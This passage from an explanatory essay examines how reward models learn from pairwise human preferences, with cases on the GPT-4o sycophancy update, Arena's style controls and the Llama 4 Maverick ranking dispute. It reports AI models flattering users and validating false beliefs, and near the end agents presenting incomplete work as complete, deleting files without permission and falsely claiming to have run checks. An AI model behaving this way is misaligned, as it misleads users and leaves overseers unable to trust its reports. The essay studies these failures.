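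| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range of scores helped only when the range was used cautiously, by judging each response on the score it should fall below only 1% of the time. A helpful but dangerous response does badly on this measure, but so would a harmless joke that half the annotators love and half hate, because the range doesn't show why people disagree.

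The spread is also hard to interpret because, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out, pairwise labels can't determine its size. If two responses have average scores of 2 and 1 and a spread of 1 each, the first should win 76% of the time. Doubling all four numbers gives the same prediction. The paper proposes adding two rough labels to each response, one for whether it meets a low standard of quality and one for a high standard. In the tests, those labels came from other reward models or from judges' scores, so the result depends on the standards those models or judges used.

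*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case of these models, in which the difference between two responses' scores always has the same spread and shape. Relaxing that assumption lets a model capture more of what is in the data, but a bell curve still has only one peak, so it can't represent a response that some people rate very high and others very low. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, therefore borrow a technique from image generation. Their model refines random noise into a score, and repeating this produces many scores that can cluster around several peaks. When they checked it against repeated human annotations, it produced more peaks where people disagreed more. But when the training data contain only preferences, the researchers have to supply target scores themselves, with a fixed distance between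 the chosen and rejected responses, so the shape of the distribution partly reflects their choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' models draw the two responses' scores separately, although a real annotator applies the same criterion to both. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids this mismatch by training a set of complete reward functions, so that the share of functions preferring one response to another matches the share of people who do. Three functions, one for each criterion, would reproduce the cycle example exactly. In the paper's tests, such sets matched the votes more closely than the best possible single reward could.

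### A measurement, a forecast or an index

A developer who treats a reward score as a measure of some quality needs evidence that the annotators all judged responses by that quality. It is reasonable to expect this when the question is narrow, such as which answer gives the correct dose, and the annotators can look up the answer. There is much less reason to expect it when they are asked only which response is better.

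Treating the score as a forecast of votes requires fewer assumptions. A gap of 0.41 then means that about 60% of similar annotators would choose B over A, whatever their reasons. Pukdee and colleagues' analysis supports this interpretation, since the labels determine win rates. But the forecast can be wrong even with unlimited data, as in the cycle, so a developer has to check it against many labels for each pair, like the 25 that *Artificial Hivemind* collected.

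If the forecasts aren't accurate either, the score may still be a useful index with no single meaning. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes it as the utility function of a "mythical user" invented to explain everyone's choices at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behavior of the language model trained with it. Shirali and colleagues regard the trained language model as "a functional tool for decision-making" and warn against using it to represent what a population wants.

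### Whether prediction is enough

A developer could reply that a reward model only has to predict correctly which answers people choose, so it may not matter whether they chose for one reason or several. This is a good defense when the model predicts choices between the same kinds of responses, by the same kinds of people, as in its training data. In the bathroom example, the 60% forecast is exactly right.

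The defense is weaker when the developer optimizes the score. Under the standard training objective, the language model's final probability of giving a response is proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes drifting from the original model. Suppose the model originally gave answers A and B equally often. After training, it gives B 60% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, but 98% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1, even though B tells people to mix bleach and vinegar and only a modest majority of annotators preferred it.

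The forecast is still correct, since B would win a vote, but the response with more votes isn't necessarily better for people on average. Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average value can be lost by assuming that it is. They suppose that each response has a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and that users choose by a Bradley–Terry model. If users choose a response of value 1 over one of value 0 about 99% of the time, and each gives only one label, then for some populations any training method can fall short of the best possible average value by a factor of at least 2.5. If users choose even more reliably, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad as the best that any method could guarantee, and the penalty for drifting can make it much worse.

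Those are worst cases, and ordinary scores can do much better. Shirali and colleagues relabeled the HH-RLHF dataset as if a third of annotators preferred long texts, a third short ones and a third medium ones. A reward model trained on the anonymous labels agreed with the average preference on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on labels from all three types of annotator for every pair raised this to 93.9%.

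Another approach is to train directly on the pairwise preferences without a score. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a language model whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other model. In the cycle example, that model would give each of the three responses a third of the time, which represents the disagreement better than a three-way tie in scores. Gölz and colleagues show that the method also achieves the best possible worst case. But without a penalty for drifting, the model would choose answer B every time, because B wins a majority and the labels never recorded the danger.

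Optimization also changes which responses annotators see next. As the language model improves, a response is compared with different alternatives, so its Borda count can change even if people's preferences don't.

A reward model may also misjudge responses to new prompts. The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Pitis and colleagues argue that most preference labels are not basic, because the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. A reward model that learned from patients' questions to favor simple answers could easily favor them for doctors too. Testing it on more questions from patients would not reveal the problem.

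The same score can also be wrong for a new group of people. If a hospital used the reward model from the bathroom example and 80% of its staff judged answers on safety, B would win only 20% of their votes, but the model would still predict 60%. A developer who had recorded the criteria could correct the forecast by raising the safety share from 40% to 80%. With only the combined score, the developer would have to collect new labels from the staff.

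## What models trained or ranked on unspecified preferences do

Suppose a chatbot trained on people's choices turns out to flatter its users. There are three main explanations:

- People valued the trait. They enjoyed the flattery and chose it for that reason.
- The trait misled them about something else they valued. They wanted an accurate answer, and the one that agreed with them seemed more accurate.
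- Optimization enlarged a slight preference. People chose the flattering answer only a little more than half the time, but training made flattery the norm.

These explanations can overlap. Optimization can explain how a slight preference became a strong trait, but not where the preference came from. As with length, telling people that the flattering answer was wrong could separate those it misled from those who wanted flattery.

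### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-up rates one response instead of comparing two, but the criterion is just as unspecified, since a user might give one because the answer was correct or because it was kind.

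OpenAI believes that the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with several other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. This early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

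Before the release, the automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. The release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response despite the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

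The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences. If users' approval had pushed the model toward flattery, the extra approval would have appeared in the test as an improvement.

Optimization explains this history best, because users' tastes can't have changed much in a week but the balance of reward signals did. The reason users approved is less clear. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for their business plan may enjoy the praise or may believe it, and the rating is the same either way.

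OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI lacked a way to check a new model against that criterion before release. Relabeling the thumbs-up button "accurate" might have helped a little, but users who believed the praise would still have pressed it.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. Its plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could help especially with misled users, who would have time to find out that the business plan was bad.

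### Whether people choose agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for agreement in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which agreed more with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of annotators' choices on new pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

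Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which response won. But no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful responses were also more likely to win. In some versions of the analysis, an authoritative tone was a better predictor than agreement, which fits the evidence from Hosking and colleagues on assertiveness.

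In another experiment, crowdworkers read a message from someone who believed a common misconception. They chose between a persuasive reply that agreed and a reply that explained the mistake. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The workers were judging someone else's conversation and couldn't look anything up, so a taste for flattery is an unlikely reason for their errors. The persuasive replies probably misled them. (The researchers had picked each of these replies from 4,096 attempts, so ordinary ones would presumably mislead fewer people.)

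More recent evidence suggests that the general preference for agreement is weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Each gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen response agreed more than the alternative, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

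| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen response agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

An annotator who picks the response that agrees with a user's correct factual claim may simply value accuracy. The figure for invalid moral claims on Arena is harder to justify. Arena's voters write their own prompts, so some may have wanted to hear that they were in the right, but others may have found the agreeable answer convincing.

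Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That seems right about the labels, but even a weak preference can matter once a developer optimizes for it. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won about 59% of comparisons, excluding ties. If a reward model learned exactly that advantage, training as strong as in the bathroom example (a $\beta$ of 0.1) would raise the share of agreeable answers from half to 97%.

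Real training is less predictable, because reward models also learn to favor truthfulness and other qualities. Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to praise writing the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses were less likely to repeat such mistakes. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

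### Naming truthfulness or supportiveness

Sharma and colleagues also tested the effect of giving the reward model a criterion. They began each conversation with an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then picked less sycophantic responses.

In the hardest test, researchers told a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception. The ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic reply for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A judge that always preferred the truth would have done so for about 25%, because some sets of replies contained no correction to pick. Asking the reward model for truthfulness closed only part of this gap, and a judge asked for truthfulness still has to know what is true.

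Naming a different criterion can increase the reward for agreeing with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

For each value, the researchers then trained one small Llama model on the rubric that favored it and another on a rubric that favored its opposite. After 10 steps of training, the models trained to favor the values agreed inappropriately only 0.3 percentage points more often than their counterparts. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3.0 points on average and 6.0 for supportiveness. This is fairly direct evidence that optimization can enlarge a slight preference, though here the preference came from an LLM judge.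 The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among rubrics for 20 random values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

A model can become more sycophantic without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement increased in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 points. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Better preference labels wouldn't necessarily prevent sycophancy caused by information about the user.

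### Arena's controls for length and tone

Arena uses votes to rank whole models, so its Bradley–Terry formula gives each model one score, whatever the prompt. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style in August 2024:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores, each $z$ is a difference in style between their answers, and each $\gamma$ is the weight of that difference. The style features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The difference in length is divided by the total length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens (word fragments) count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than when they have 500 and 520 (0.02).

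Length had by far the largest effect. With the controls on, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude tied for first place. (Claude also rose when Movva and colleagues reversed votes against refusals, so style wasn't the only thing holding it back.)

The controls show that length and formatting are associated with winning, but not why. Voters who take length as a sign of quality may be right. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Controlling for length then removes some of the quality that Arena wants to measure. By calling these features "style" and subtracting their effects, Arena has partly decided what "better" should mean. Subtracting an effect is easier to defend when it comes from a bias that nobody could value,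 such as the advantage that Arena found in 2026 for the response on the left in one type of comparison.

In 2025, Arena added controls for emojis and emotional tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes the second result to users who asked for abuse with prompts like "Roast me". Those voters wanted harshness, so a ranking that treated it as a bias would misrepresent their preferences.

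### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Maverick model reached second place on Arena, but Meta had released a different version to the public. Arena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the high-ranking version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's launch announcement did attribute the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customized models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

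Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often used emoticons. The model fell from second to fifth place with style control on. The standard version, which Arena tested a few days later, ranked 32nd.

Ranks exaggerate small differences in score, but length and formatting seem to explain only part of the gap between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick. The experimental version may also have benefited from its tone or given better answers in some respects. The standard version was not especially weak. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of 101 models at its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

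This is the clearest of the three cases in which a developer optimized for votes, but the voters' original preference wasn't necessarily slight. The published results also don't show which voters enjoyed the chatty style and which mistook it for quality. Asking voters to choose the more accurate answer might have reduced the advantage of emojis, but a developer could also tune a model to sound accurate.

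The ranking also misled people because they couldn't download the model that had earned second place. This problem was unrelated to the question voters were asked, and testing the released version solved it. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked scores as "preliminary" for models it tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes come in.

### Arena's questions in late 2026

Arena's *How It Works* now tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs", then choose the one they prefer. Visitors are therefore meant to judge by their own needs, but the instructions don't specify what those needs are.

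Arena has done more to divide the votes by task. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists separate rankings for search, documents and web development, among others. In November 2025, Arena added eight occupational categories, including medicine and healthcare, and a ranking based on the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. It has also turned off style control by default for search, because style affects votes differently there.

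Ranking models separately for each kind of prompt helps if voters want different things from different kinds of prompt, but not if people with the same prompt use different criteria or miss the same error.

In June 2026, Arena stopped using pairwise votes to evaluate AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It instead randomly assigned models to users' tasks and measured five named outcomes, including whether the user marked the task a success, whether praise outnumbered complaints and whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist. It then averaged the results, so Arena, rather than each voter, decided how much each outcome counted.

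It was still unsettled how to measure these outcomes after they were named. "Steerability" originally meant how well an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. An agent that made no mistakes therefore earned no credit, while making more mistakes gave an agent more chances to earn it. In September 2026, Arena changed the definition to count every turn it could judge.

Users' approval is also a poor guide to faults they can't see. Arena found that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as complete, and a user who believes the claim has no reason to complain. In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate Arena Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions on failures such as deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have run checks.
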